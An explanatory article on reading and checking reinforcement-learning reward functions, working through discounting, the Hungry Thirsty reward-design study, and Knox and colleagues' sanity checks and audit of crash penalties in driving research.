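# Reading reward functions in reinforcement learning, and explaining learned behaviour with decomposed rewards and specification languages

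## Reward, return and policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. Its designer writes a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each step the agent takes, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to make the total of these numbers as large as possible. Even when the rule is one line of code, it is hard to work out what behaviour it will produce, and experts often get it wrong. Looking inside the trained agent does not help much either, since it is usually a deep neural network, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) describes the internal mechanisms of such networks as opaque.

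### A robot, a door and a wet patch

A delivery robot in an office building must collect a parcel, bring it to a door, and avoid a wet patch on the floor. A *state* describes the situation at one moment, which here means where the robot stands and whether it has the parcel. An *action* is a move the robot can make, such as a step to the left. Each action leads to a new state, which may depend partly on chance because the wheels can slip. The robot keeps acting until it reaches the door. The sequence of states and actions from start to end is a *trajectory*.

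For the last leg of the trip, with the parcel already on board, suppose the designer chooses this *reward function*: +10 for the step that reaches the door, −1 for a step on the wet patch, and 0 for any other step. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, write such a function as $R(s, a, s')$, which maps the state, the action and the next state to a number. The reward therefore depends only on the latest step, so the state has to include whether the robot has the parcel. If the state held only the robot's position, no function of this form could distinguish arriving with the parcel from arriving without it.

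The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a trajectory, and training tries to maximise it. Knox and colleagues preferred to reason about scores for whole trajectories rather than rewards for single steps because they found the consequences easier to analyse, a judgement they call subjective. For example, suppose the robot has two routes to the door, a dry one that takes 8 steps and a wet one that takes 4, the second of which lands on the patch. The dry route has a return of 10 and the wet route a return of 10 − 1 = 9, so the dry route scores higher, as the designer presumably wanted.

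Training algorithms mostly don't add rewards up at face value, though. They multiply each reward by a *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 written γ (gamma), once for every step of delay:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots = \sum_{k} \gamma^k r_k$$

Here $r_0$ is the reward for the first step, which counts in full, so a reward on the eighth step picks up seven factors of γ. With γ = 0.9:

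- dry route: $10 \times 0.9^7 \approx 4.78$
- wet route: $-1 \times 0.9 + 10 \times 0.9^3 = -0.9 + 7.29 = 6.39$

Now the wet route wins comfortably, and nobody has touched the reward function.

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives two reasons for discounting. It keeps the return finite when a task can go on for ever, as long as the rewards are bounded. It also puts more weight on early rewards, which generally pushes the agent to reach its goal sooner. Discounting also amounts to assuming that everything stops with probability 1 − γ at each step, which helps explain the robot's choice. At γ = 0.9, that probability is 10%, so the robot has a 73% chance of lasting the three further steps that the wet route needs after its first, but only a 48% chance of lasting the seven that the dry route needs. This difference outweighs the penalty for one splash.

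It would be natural to guess that lowering γ always favours the short wet route. It doesn't.

| γ | Return, dry route | Return, wet route | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | dry |
| 0.98 | 8.68 | 8.43 | dry |
| 0.9 | 4.78 | 6.39 | wet |
| 0.3 | 0.002 | −0.03 | dry |

The ranking flips at discount factors of about 0.97 and 0.32. Below the lower threshold, the +10 for reaching the door is discounted to almost nothing on either route, while the −1 comes on the second step and is discounted much less. Neither threshold appears in the reward function, because both depend on the lengths of the routes and the location of the patch.

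Murphy treats the choice of γ as part of the design, as much as the reward function, and illustrates it with an even smaller world, a line of three cells with a terminal cell at each end, one of which gives a reward of 1 on entry. With γ = 0, only the final move into the goal has any value. With γ = 1, an agent in the middle cell has no reason to prefer moving towards the goal over moving away from it, because it can always turn round and get there eventually. With γ = 0.9, the shortest path is best. The delivery robot also has no reason to hurry when γ = 1. A dry route of 80 steps has a return of 10, the same as the dry route of 8, so the rule as written does not penalise a robot for wandering around the building before delivering the parcel.

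### Policies and Q-values

A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each available action. When chance is involved, the same policy can produce many trajectories, so the natural score for a policy is its expected return, the average return over those trajectories. An *optimal policy* has an expected return at least as high as any other policy's from every state. There can be several optimal policies, as in the dawdling robot example.

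A *Q-value* is the return to expect after taking a given action in a given state and then following a given policy. The last part of that definition is easy to skip over, and it matters. Put the robot at the fork between the two routes with γ = 0.9, and let the policy from then on be to carry on along whichever route it has entered. The wet turn has a Q-value of 6.39 and the dry turn 4.78. Now let the policy from then on be the optimal one, and allow the robot to turn round. One step down the dry route, its best move is to go back to the fork and take the wet route after all. That wastes two steps and gives the dry turn a Q-value of $0.9^2 \times 6.39 \approx 5.18$. The state, the action and the reward function are all the same as before, and the number is different because the assumed future is different. (To keep the arithmetic simple, let the corridors be one-way from here on, so that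 4.78 and 6.39 are the optimal Q-values too.)

Optimal Q-values, written $Q^*$, obey a recursion, the Bellman optimality equation. When no chance is involved it reads

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus γ times the value of the best action available next. If chance is involved, we average over the possible next states. This lets us work backwards from the door. The final step of the wet route is worth 10, so the step before it is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. The step on the patch is worth −1 + 0.9 × 9 = 7.1, and the turn at the fork is worth 0.9 × 7.1 = 6.39, as before. An agent that has the optimal Q-values can act well just by taking the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

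### Stated reward, optimal behaviour, learned behaviour

Someone who asks what this robot will do, or why it did what it did, may be asking about any of three things.

One is the stated reward, which fits on a line: +10, −1, otherwise 0. Another is the optimal behaviour, which is whatever would maximise the return under that rule. At γ = 0.9, this is to drive through the puddle. The optimal behaviour isn't written down anywhere, so someone has to calculate it from the rule, the discount factor and the floor plan. This takes a minute with two routes, but may be infeasible for a whole building with moving people and slipping wheels.

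The learned behaviour is what the trained agent actually does. It depends on all of the above and on how training went, including which routes the robot tried, how long the run lasted, and whether it settled early on a mediocre policy. For a small grid, the result can be a table of Q-values that a patient person could read line by line. A robot that steers by camera has too many possible states for a table, so it uses a neural network to approximate the Q-values or the policy, and the network can't be read line by line. Of the three, only the stated reward is reliably short.

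Distinguishing them matters in practice because the same wet wheels can have different causes. If γ was 0.9 and training worked, the robot is maximising its return, and the designer should change the rule. Raising the penalty from 1 to 3 would be enough, since the wet route's return would fall to 7.29 − 2.7 = 4.59, below the dry route's 4.78. If γ was 1, the dry route is optimal and the robot never found it during training. The rule then already ranks the routes correctly, and the designer should fix the training instead. Watching the robot is not enough to tell which of these happened. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) makes the same point about reward functions learned from people: when the trained agent fails, it is often unclear whether the reward was wrong or the training fell short.

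The mismatch can also go unnoticed when the robot behaves well. Suppose γ was 0.9 and the robot still takes the dry route. The designer is pleased, but the robot has trained badly by the standard of its reward function, and a longer or better training run might well send it through the puddle.

According to Analytics India Magazine, researchers at the AI laboratory DeepMind use a related scheme that distinguishes an ideal specification (the designer's wishes), a design specification (the blueprint used to build the system) and a revealed specification (the behaviour). The scheme has no separate category for optimal behaviour, but it does include wishes, which also matter in the robot example. Whether a wet wheel is worth one tenth of a delivery depends on what the people in the building care about and can't be settled by calculating returns. Most work on reading, testing and explaining rewards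 addresses one of the gaps between wishes, specification and behaviour.

### The hope behind reading rewards

Although a reward function predicts behaviour poorly on its own, the usual reason for reading it is that an objective may be much simpler than the behaviour that achieves it. The classic statement of this view is in Ng and Russell's 2000 paper, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. The paper, as quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, describes the reward function, rather than the policy, as "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

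A reward function is more likely than a policy to remain useful when the environment changes. If the cleaners mop a different stretch of floor tomorrow, a policy that is just a memorised list of turns becomes useless or worse, while the reward "−1 for a step on the wet patch" still applies unchanged. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) similarly argues that even a slight change in the environment, such as in how noisy the agent's movements are, will probably make a learned policy unusable but leave the reward function as good as it was.

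Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, as *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out, so a reward inferred in one environment may lead to bad choices in another. An observer who knows about the +10 and the γ of 0.9 and sees the robot take the wet route can conclude only that the penalty is below about 2.79, and it might be zero. If the same robot then stays dry in a second building, where the dry route takes only 5 steps, the penalty must also be above 0.81. More generally, the paper shows that demonstrations from at least two experts are enough to recover a transferable reward if the experts share a reward and act in sufficiently different environments. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets the learner choose the environments in which the expert demonstrates the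 task, to keep the number of demonstrations as low as possible.

Theorems show that a reward function can be more succinct than an optimal policy. Feng and Zhong (2023), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, built tasks around 3-SAT, the problem of whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a given logical formula. Simple circuits, of constant depth and modest size, can represent both the reward function and the dynamics (the rule for which state follows from which action). Representing the optimal policy is NP-complete, that is, as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Intuitively, checking an answer is easier than finding one. *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves a similar gap between rewards and optimal Q-values for another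 broad class of tasks, and reports experiments that show the gap in common test environments.

These results only partly support the hope. They are existence proofs for certain classes of task, and Feng and Zhong also construct a class in which the optimal policy is as simple to represent as the reward and the dynamics. More importantly for a human reader, to predict what a short reward function will lead to, a person still has to know the dynamics and solve the maximisation problem, at least roughly, in their head.

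Michaud and colleagues illustrate this hope with an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. A friend drives you to the airport in a city you don't know. You can't predict any of the turns, but you can confidently predict that you will end up at the airport. They expect the gap between simple objectives and complicated policies to widen as agents become more capable. They qualify this forecast by saying that human objectives are probably too complicated to write down by hand, and that someone must still study policies to catch the failures that come from imperfect training.

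The airport example also works partly because the passenger only cares about arriving. Someone who knows the delivery robot's reward function and trusts its training can likewise predict that the parcel will get to the door, since both routes end there. The same knowledge and trust don't help predict whether the wheels will be wet, because that depends on the route.

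## Predicting the behaviour a reward function asks for

The delivery robot stops when it reaches the door, so it can collect the +10 only once, and we can find its best behaviour by comparing two routes. Many tasks don't end when the agent collects a reward. If the agent can return to a state, it can collect that state's reward again, and its best behaviour then depends on how much reward it can collect per step and for how long.

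Knox's lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* gives an example in which a designer wants an agent on a grid to reach a goal cell quickly. The reward is +1 for each step towards the goal and 0 for any other step, with no discounting. An agent that alternates between stepping towards the goal and stepping away earns 1 every two steps indefinitely, and entering the goal would end this, so an agent that maximises its return never reaches the goal. If the reward is instead −1 for every step until the goal, the return is minus the number of steps taken, and the agent maximises it by reaching the goal as quickly as possible.

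### The Hungry Thirsty task

It is tempting to think that people with training would see this sort of thing coming. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, tested that by watching 30 people with a background in reinforcement learning write reward functions for a toy world, Hungry Thirsty. They took it, with small changes, from Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*

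The world is a 6 × 6 or 4 × 4 grid with a few walls. Food and water are in two different, randomly chosen corners. On each of 200 steps, the agent can move one cell, eat or drink. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty. On each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The aim is to be hungry on as few steps as possible. The way to do that is to drink, walk to the food, eat until thirsty, then walk back to the water and repeat.

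The reward depends only on hunger and thirst, so a reward function here is four numbers. In order, they are the rewards for being

- hungry and thirsty
- hungry but not thirsty
- thirsty but not hungry
- neither.

The aim alone is written [0, 0, 1, 1]. Anything else is *reward shaping*, extra reward that guides learning rather than measuring the outcome wanted. Shaping can help, as Singh and colleagues found when they tried 3,240 sets of four numbers on a simple learning agent. The best set was [−0.05, −0.01, 1.0, 0.5], which makes being hungry and thirsty slightly worse than being only hungry, while [0, 0, 1, 1] did very poorly. Some sets rewarded not being thirsty so much that the agent hardly ate.

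### What 30 practitioners wrote

The participants came from four US research universities: one postdoctoral researcher, 17 PhD students, 5 research master's students and 7 advanced undergraduates. Each had done research on reinforcement learning, used it in research, or passed a course that covered it in depth. They had an hour to choose a reward function, a training algorithm and its settings, including γ, and train the best agent they could. They thought aloud while an experimenter took notes. Everyone had to train at least three agents, and the food and water were in new corners each time, so a good reward function had to work wherever they were. Five minutes before the end, participants handed in their best combination. They received $40, plus $10 if their agent finished in the top ten. The first 12 struggled on the 6 × 6 grid, so the other 18 used the smaller one.

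To judge the results, Booth and colleagues took the luck of training out of the picture. They used value iteration, which applies the Bellman equation over and over until the values settle, and so finds a near-optimal policy directly. For each placement of food and water they did this once with [0, 0, 1, 1] and γ = 0.99, and once with the participant's own reward and γ. Then they ran each policy for 100 episodes and counted the steps without hunger. If the two averages matched, the reward function was valid for that placement. This is a test of the optimal behaviour and not of the learned behaviour. (The paper's computational experiments, which compare training algorithms, deal with the latter.)

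With food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 reward functions (83%) were valid, compared with only 14 (47%) when they were in opposite corners. The opposite-corner layout was harder on the large grid, where 4 of 12 reward functions were valid, but even on the 16-cell grid 8 of 18 people failed.

All but one of the participants (97%) shaped their rewards, although every available algorithm could learn from [0, 0, 1, 1]. They had some reason to, since the bonus depended on the agent's cumulative score and shaping lets many algorithms solve this task faster. However, shaping can also change which behaviour is best. Some forms of shaping provably avoid this, but improvised shaping isn't guaranteed to.

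### One participant's reward as arithmetic

Participant 25 submitted the rewards [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0]. They considered it best to be neither hungry nor thirsty and worst to be both, so they gave those states the maximum of 1 and −1. They thought being only hungry was better than being only thirsty, so they gave those states 0.3 and −0.35. This ranking is defensible when each state is considered on its own, since a thirsty agent that has just eaten can't eat again until it has walked to the water and back.

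One way to spend the 200 steps is to stand at the water and drink on every step. An agent that does this is always hungry and never thirsty, and it earns 0.3 per step.

The other way is the loop between water and food. On the 4 × 4 grid they are 3 steps apart in the easiest layout and 9 in the hardest. At 3 steps, the agent reaches the food before thirst strikes with probability 0.9³ ≈ 0.73, and otherwise it turns back early. Once at the food, it spends an average of nine steps neither hungry nor thirsty, then one step on which it has eaten but thirst has arrived. Then it walks back at −1 per step. At 9 steps, it reaches the food in time with probability 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39, and the walk back is three times as long. Averaging over lucky and unlucky trips gives the following for one round trip, from one drink to the next:

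| Steps spent | Reward per step | 3 steps apart | 9 steps apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| hungry and thirsty | −1.0 | 2.98 | 6.74 |
| hungry, not thirsty | 0.3 | 3.44 | 6.51 |
| thirsty, not hungry | −0.35 | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| neither | 1.0 | 6.56 | 3.49 |
| Total steps | | 13.71 | 17.13 |
| Total reward | | 4.36 | −1.43 |
| Reward per step | | 0.32 | −0.08 |

At 3 steps, cycling is slightly better than drinking, 0.32 to 0.30. At 9 steps, drinking is much better, and the agent does best by drinking forever and never eating. Booth and colleagues also report this as the optimal policy for this reward function. The estimate assumes that every move succeeds, that a drink always leaves the agent not thirsty, and that the agent turns back as soon as it becomes thirsty. It also leaves out discounting and any effects at the start and end of the 200 steps.

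If participant 25's other three numbers stay the same, cycling wins at 3 steps only when the fourth is below about 0.32, and participant 25's 0.3 is just under that. Cycling wins at 9 steps only when the fourth number is below about −0.32, so 0.3 is too high by about 0.62. The designer would have to *punish* the state that the ranking puts second, and I doubt that anyone ranking states would think of doing so.

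### Ranking states instead of adding up rewards

Booth and colleagues found from the transcripts that 83% of participants, like participant 25, ranked states by how good it is to be in them and turned the ranking into numbers. Only about 30% mentioned rewards accumulating or how often the agent would visit a state. The researchers regard this as the main cause of the invalid reward functions, and cite a 2015 study by Knox and Stone in which non-experts who trained agents by giving feedback were similarly short-sighted.

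The cause of the failures is less certain than the percentages. Ranking states doesn't guarantee failure, since 25 people ranked states and only 16 submitted a reward function that failed, so at least nine ranked states and succeeded. The study also had no comparison group told to think about accumulation. Even participants who recognised the problem could fail. Participant 23 remarked that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was a mistake, because the agent would stay at the water collecting it instead of looking for food, but submitted [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], which gives 0.5 for that state and fails when food and water are in opposite corners.

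The study also covers only one gridworld, 29 of the 30 participants were students, and they had an hour, much less time than a practitioner would spend on a real project. Because the corners were chosen at random, someone who trained only a few agents may never have seen the hardest layout. But most real projects are harder than this task, because they have more than four numbers to set and often nobody can write down the true aim as precisely as [0, 0, 1, 1].

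### Looking for cycles that pay

The arithmetic for participant 25 can be used to read reward functions in general. The reader lists behaviours the agent can repeat, such as standing still, stepping back and forth, or going round a loop, and includes the behaviour the designer wants. The reader then divides the reward for one round of each behaviour by the number of steps it takes. When episodes are long and γ is close to 1, the cycle with the highest reward per step usually gives the highest return, however the individual states rank. If the task can end, the reader also compares the best cycle with finishing, because the reward for approaching a goal failed on that comparison.

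Here are the rates for four Hungry Thirsty reward functions, with the same simplifications as before:

| Reward function | Staying at the water | Cycling, 3 steps apart | Cycling, 9 steps apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 0, 1, 1], the aim itself | 0 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| [−0.05, −0.01, 1.0, 0.5], best found by Singh and colleagues | −0.01 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], participant 23 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.39 |
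| [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0], participant 25 | 0.30 | 0.32 | −0.08 |

The first two rewards pass in both layouts because staying at the water earns zero or slightly negative reward. Both participants' rewards pass at 3 steps and fail at 9, so checking only the easy layout would have missed the problem. It therefore helps to check several layouts, especially the one where the intended behaviour takes longest. The environment's other rules matter too. With the same four reward numbers, if the probability of becoming thirsty were 0.05 instead of 0.1, participant 25's rate for cycling at 9 steps would rise from −0.08 to 0.23. Drinking would still earn more, but by a much smaller margin.

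After the layout, vary γ. Knox illustrates why with two loops that start from the same state. One pays 1 on its first step and 0 on its second, while the other pays 0 and then 2. Going round for ever, they return

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma^2} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}$$

so the second loop is better only if γ is above 0.5. By rate alone it would always be better, at 1 per step against 0.5.

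In Hungry Thirsty, the preferred behaviour changes at a much higher γ, roughly 0.95 for participant 25's reward in the easy layout with the agent starting at the water. With γ = 0.99, cycling has a return of about 31.4, compared with 30 for drinking forever. With γ = 0.9, the returns are about 2.8 and 3. So even in the easy layout, where this reward looked fine, it works only for an agent that discounts lightly.

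With a discount factor of γ, a reward shrinks to a tenth of its value after $\log 0.1 / \log \gamma$ steps, which is about 22 steps for γ = 0.9, 229 for 0.99 and 2,301 for 0.999. Knox applies this to self-driving cars, which often make ten decisions a second. At that rate, a reward shrinks to a tenth after 2.2 seconds for γ = 0.9 and 23 seconds for γ = 0.99. A large penalty for an event a minute away would therefore have almost no effect on what such a car does.

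A single cycle that earns more reward than the intended behaviour shows that a reward function is wrong, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the function is right, because the reader may have missed it. The candidate cycles are easy to list in a world with two interesting corners, but a robot with a dozen joints can repeat itself in far more ways than anyone could write down.

### Later studies of reading and writing rewards

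Participants in the Hungry Thirsty study mostly wrote reward functions, and reading someone else's could be easier or harder than writing one. There has been little evidence on reading them. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) noted that a few studies had asked people to predict an agent's actions or pick out its best trajectory, but that there was no comprehensive way to assess how well people understand rewards.

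Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, came closer to testing whether people can read a reward function. They showed 11 practitioners pairs of reward functions for Hungry Thirsty and asked which one better reflected an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories. Given only the numbers and the ranked trajectories, participants picked the reward function that trained better agents 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But 55% of them did no better than chance. Three got every pair right, so some people can do it, but one of those three wrote that it is "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess". The pairs were probably harder than average, because the researchers looked for reward functions that differed in scale or that ranked states by immediate reward. They also scored answers by how well trained agents performed, so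 the scores depend on learned behaviour as well as optimal behaviour.

Reward functions don't seem to get easier to write when there are more weights to set. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du et al., 2026) asked practitioners to tune eight weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that must land on a pad. Five of them could see the return their weights gave each of 30 video clips, which were arranged in pairs with an expert's preference marked. These five adjusted the weights 50 times on average, and agents trained on the resulting rewards landed on the pad in 20% of attempts. The standard error was also 20 percentage points. If that is the error across participants, the five success rates must have been close to one perfect score and four zeros. Such trial and error is still the usual practice, according to *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*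 (Shi and Knox, 2026).

The main contrary evidence comes from people with much less training. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) recruited participants online, most of whom had never taken an AI course. Fifteen of them saw tables of rewards for a robot carrying a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks and a self-driving car collecting a passenger. For each table, they chose which of three videos showed the behaviour it would produce. They were right 91% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Another 15 people watched a video and wrote rewards to produce the behaviour in it. They succeeded 47% of the time, and participants in two follow-up versions did so 67% of the time.

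Complete beginners did far better at reading rewards than practitioners did in Hungry Thirsty. Part of the gap must come from the format, since picking one video out of three is easier than predicting behaviour from scratch. But the tasks also differed. Rani and colleagues used small worlds with no chance events, in which, as they point out, an agent can't get stuck in a loop. Readers of their tables therefore never had to work out whether an agent would get more reward by repeating something for ever, such as standing at the water in Hungry Thirsty. None of these studies gave the same people one task with loops and another without, so it is still unclear how much of the difficulty comes from the accumulation of reward and how much from other features of Hungry Thirsty.

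## Checking a reward function against human judgement

Finding the best behaviour under a reward function is hard, but we can test the function without training an agent. People can often say which of two trajectories they prefer, and it is easy to add up the rewards along each one to get its return. If everyone agrees that one trajectory is worse but it has the higher return, the reward function is wrong.

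The comparison is one of eight "sanity checks" that Knox and colleagues proposed and then applied to published research on self-driving cars. In his lecture, Knox calls it the most powerful method he knows of for finding faults in a reward function.

### A crash and a parked car

Suppose a car earns 1 for each kilometre of a 10 km trip, and a crash costs it *c* and ends the trip. Three trajectories matter here:

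- The car arrives, for a return of 10.
- The car stays parked, for a return of 0.
- The car drives well until it crashes halfway, for a return of 5 − *c*.

Presumably everyone with a stake would rather leave the car parked than send it out to a certain crash. The reward function ranks these options the same way only if the crash penalty *c* is more than 5. With a penalty of 4, the crash has a return of 1, which is higher than the return for staying parked.

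In general, a reward function passes if it gives trajectory A a lower return than trajectory B exactly when people prefer B to A. A single counterexample proves the reward function is flawed but doesn't measure how bad the flaw is, although a pair that people feel strongly about, like this one, gives some idea.

### How much risk the numbers accept

A penalty of 20 passes that check easily. But drivers don't choose between parking and a certain crash. They choose between parking and a small chance of a crash, so Knox and colleagues also ask what chance the reward function would accept. Let *p* be the probability that the trip succeeds. The *indifference point* is the value of *p* at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

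$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{arrive}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

With *c* = 20 this becomes 0 = 10*p* − 15(1 − *p*), so *p* = 0.6. Under this reward function, any car that arrives more than 60% of the time should drive.

Kilometres per collision are easier to judge than probabilities. At *p* = 0.6 the car completes 1.5 trips for every crash, which makes 15 km, plus the 5 km it covers on the trip that ends badly. That is 20 km per collision. The general formula is

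$$\text{km per collision} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p} + 0.5\right) \times \text{trip length}$$

With a reward of 1 per kilometre and 0 for parking, driving breaks even when the number of kilometres per crash equals the crash penalty, so a penalty of 20 gives 20 km. A designer who wants the car to stay parked unless it can drive a million kilometres per crash therefore has to set *c* to a million. Someone who picks penalties by how bad each event feels, as most participants in the Hungry Thirsty study did, is unlikely to choose that value.

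The simple rule fails when the agent is penalised for staying parked, and many reward functions do penalise time to make the agent hurry. If the penalty for staying parked is 5 and nothing else changes, the indifference point drops to 0.4, or about 12 km per collision. The time penalty has nothing to do with safety, but it raises the collision rate at which driving still scores better than parking.

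Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money to get sensible reward values without guessing. Governments already do this for risks to life. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If a kilometre of travel is worth a dollar to the passenger, the penalty for a crash that kills one person should be at least 11.6 million times the reward for travelling a kilometre.

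### The other six checks

A reward function has a problem if it fails either of two further checks. One is for unsafe shaping. The reader picks out any terms that reward a way of driving instead of an outcome, then asks whether the designer used a shaping method that provably leaves the best behaviour unchanged, or at least has a persuasive argument that the shaping is safe. For example, a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is acting unpredictably.

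The check for loopholes needs a trained agent. If the agent keeps doing something undesirable, you can compute the return of a trajectory that contains the behaviour, then remove the behaviour with as few other changes as possible and compute the return again. If the original trajectory has a higher return, the reward function probably encourages the behaviour.

Knox and colleagues treat the remaining four as warnings that call for a closer look:

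- Missing attributes. If no term covers passenger comfort, the car is free to brake and accelerate as hard as it likes.
- Redundant attributes. A collision penalty and a charge for repairs both count damage to the car.
- Trial-and-error design. A designer who adjusts the reward until the trained agent behaves well may have fitted it to one training algorithm and one length of training. Knox and colleagues accept the practice for a separate shaping reward, or when watching the agent changes the designer's mind about what the task is.
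- Incomplete description. A paper that omits the reward function, the discount factor, the rules for ending an episode or the length of a time step may come from a team that gave them little thought.

### An audit of driving research

Knox and colleagues applied the checks to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, most of them from top robotics and machine learning venues. They studied 10 in detail, which took a lot of correspondence because only one described its problem completely.

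Thirteen of the 19 papers clearly used shaping, and two more arguably did. The shaping rewarded cars for staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking, or steering straight. The team studied 10 papers in detail, including eight of the 13, and none of those eight separated the shaping from the true reward or argued that the shaping was safe. Eight research groups described how they had designed their rewards, and all of them had used trial and error.

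Nine of the ten detailed cases allowed a comparison between crashing and parking. In the other, a collision seems to have been impossible. The estimated returns are below. Units differ from row to row, so returns can only be compared within a row.

| Task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |
| Crossing a junction with a clear view | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
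| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Town driving, benchmark of the CARLA simulator | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Town driving, after imitating human drivers | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Town driving, with a separate motion planner | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| Town driving, from camera images | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Highway driving | 674 | 0 | 1,358 |
| Racing game | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |

(For the crash in a crowd, Knox and colleagues print −515.71, but the reward formula gives −2,342, and that is also the value that leads to their final result.)

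Seven of the nine reward functions score the crash higher than the alternative. The individual terms show why. In the CARLA benchmark, completely wrecking the car subtracts 0.00002 from the reward, while each metre of progress adds 1. In the system that starts by imitating human drivers, hitting a pedestrian subtracts 100, while travelling at 60 km/h adds 60 every tenth of a second.

The other two reward functions pass this check but fail on risk. At the junction, the reward is −0.01 for each 0.2-second step, −10 for a crash and +1 for getting across. Crossing takes about 4 seconds over 20 metres, and waiting out the 20-second limit gives a total of −1. Crossing and waiting have equal expected reward when the chance of crossing safely is 9.1/10.9 ≈ 0.83, which works out at 0.11 km per collision. The reward function for driving through a crowd is the strictest of the nine, at 1.02 km per collision.

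For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated that US drivers aged 16 and 17 who are over the legal alcohol limit travel roughly 2,000 km per police-reported collision. All nine reward functions set a lower safety standard than this. To match it, the junction's crash penalty would have to rise from 10 to about 180,000.

Arriving ranks highest in every row of the table, so a car that could always arrive safely would do so. These results therefore don't mean that the trained cars preferred crashing. The fault matters when a car can't drive safely yet, or can't on a particular day, because the reward function still favours setting out.

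The figures depend on several assumptions. Knox and colleagues often had to guess the length of a trip or the speed of the car, though they expect other reasonable guesses to give the same qualitative results. In the CARLA benchmark, for example, a car that travels more than 2 metres before crashing scores higher than a parked one. They describe the human collision rates as very rough, and police reports miss minor bumps, but only an enormous error could close a 2,000-fold gap. They also point out that one of the tasks is a racing video game, which shouldn't be held to real-world safety standards. Without it, six of the eight remaining reward functions score the crash above staying parked.

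They also calculated returns without discounting, although nearly all of the papers used a discount factor in training. Discounting would not make the seven that fail pass. In each of them, driving earns more reward than standing still on every step before the crash, and the penalty comes last, so discounting shrinks the penalty more than the rewards before it.

The papers in the table date from 2017 to 2020, but more recent reward functions still have small crash penalties. The one in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gives 1 for reaching the goal and subtracts 0.75 per collision, and a simulated car can keep driving after it hits something. A car that collides once and still arrives gets 0.25, more than it would get for not moving. In *CORAL* (2026), a system for urban driving, the reward is 100 for arriving, before scaling, −60 for crashing and −10 for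 running out of time. On those three numbers alone, a car that arrives on more than 31% of its trips has a higher expected reward for driving than for waiting, even if it crashes on all the others. The other terms in the full reward would shift that figure.

### Whether large penalties stop an agent from learning

A practical reason to keep crash penalties small is that a car crashes constantly early in training. In the 10 km example, a car that crashes every 2 km scores better by staying parked if the penalty is above 2, and a parked car never gets the practice it needs. With a penalty of a million, the car might never start learning.

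Knox and colleagues reply that a designer can give the agent a reasonably good policy to start from, or add shaping openly and rigorously. They also argue that a lenient penalty only works for a while. Whether a penalty discourages crashes without discouraging driving depends on how well the car drives. Once it manages 50 km per collision, a penalty of 20 no longer gives it any reason to stay parked when it should, so the penalty has to grow as the driving improves. But the true reward function defines the task, which shouldn't change with the skill of whoever attempts it. They therefore propose fixing the true penalty at a level that reflects acceptable real-world risk, and treating the smaller penalty during training as temporary shaping, with the penalty rising until it reaches the true value.

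This seems right in principle, but they didn't test it, and they list a demonstration as future work. Some training code also clips every reward to a fixed range, which can undo a carefully chosen penalty. Knox illustrates this with a penalty of 1,000,000 for a collision and a reward of 1 for reaching the destination. If the range is −1 to 1, clipping reduces the penalty to 1, the same size as the reward.

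### From hand checks to automatic ones

In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) found only one approach to validating reward functions in the driving literature, the eight checks. They considered driving so complex that verifying by hand that a reward function doesn't encourage undesired behaviour is impractical, and they called for automatic validation.

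In one of their examples, an obstacle blocks the road, and the car can either wait or drive into it. The roundabout reward in the audit subtracts 0.1 for every tenth of a second and 10 for a collision, so waiting 10 seconds is penalised as much as crashing. This case is easy to miss, because comparing only the crash and the parked car from the table does not cover it. Abouelazm and colleagues suggest programs that generate dangerous traffic scenarios as a possible first step towards finding such cases.

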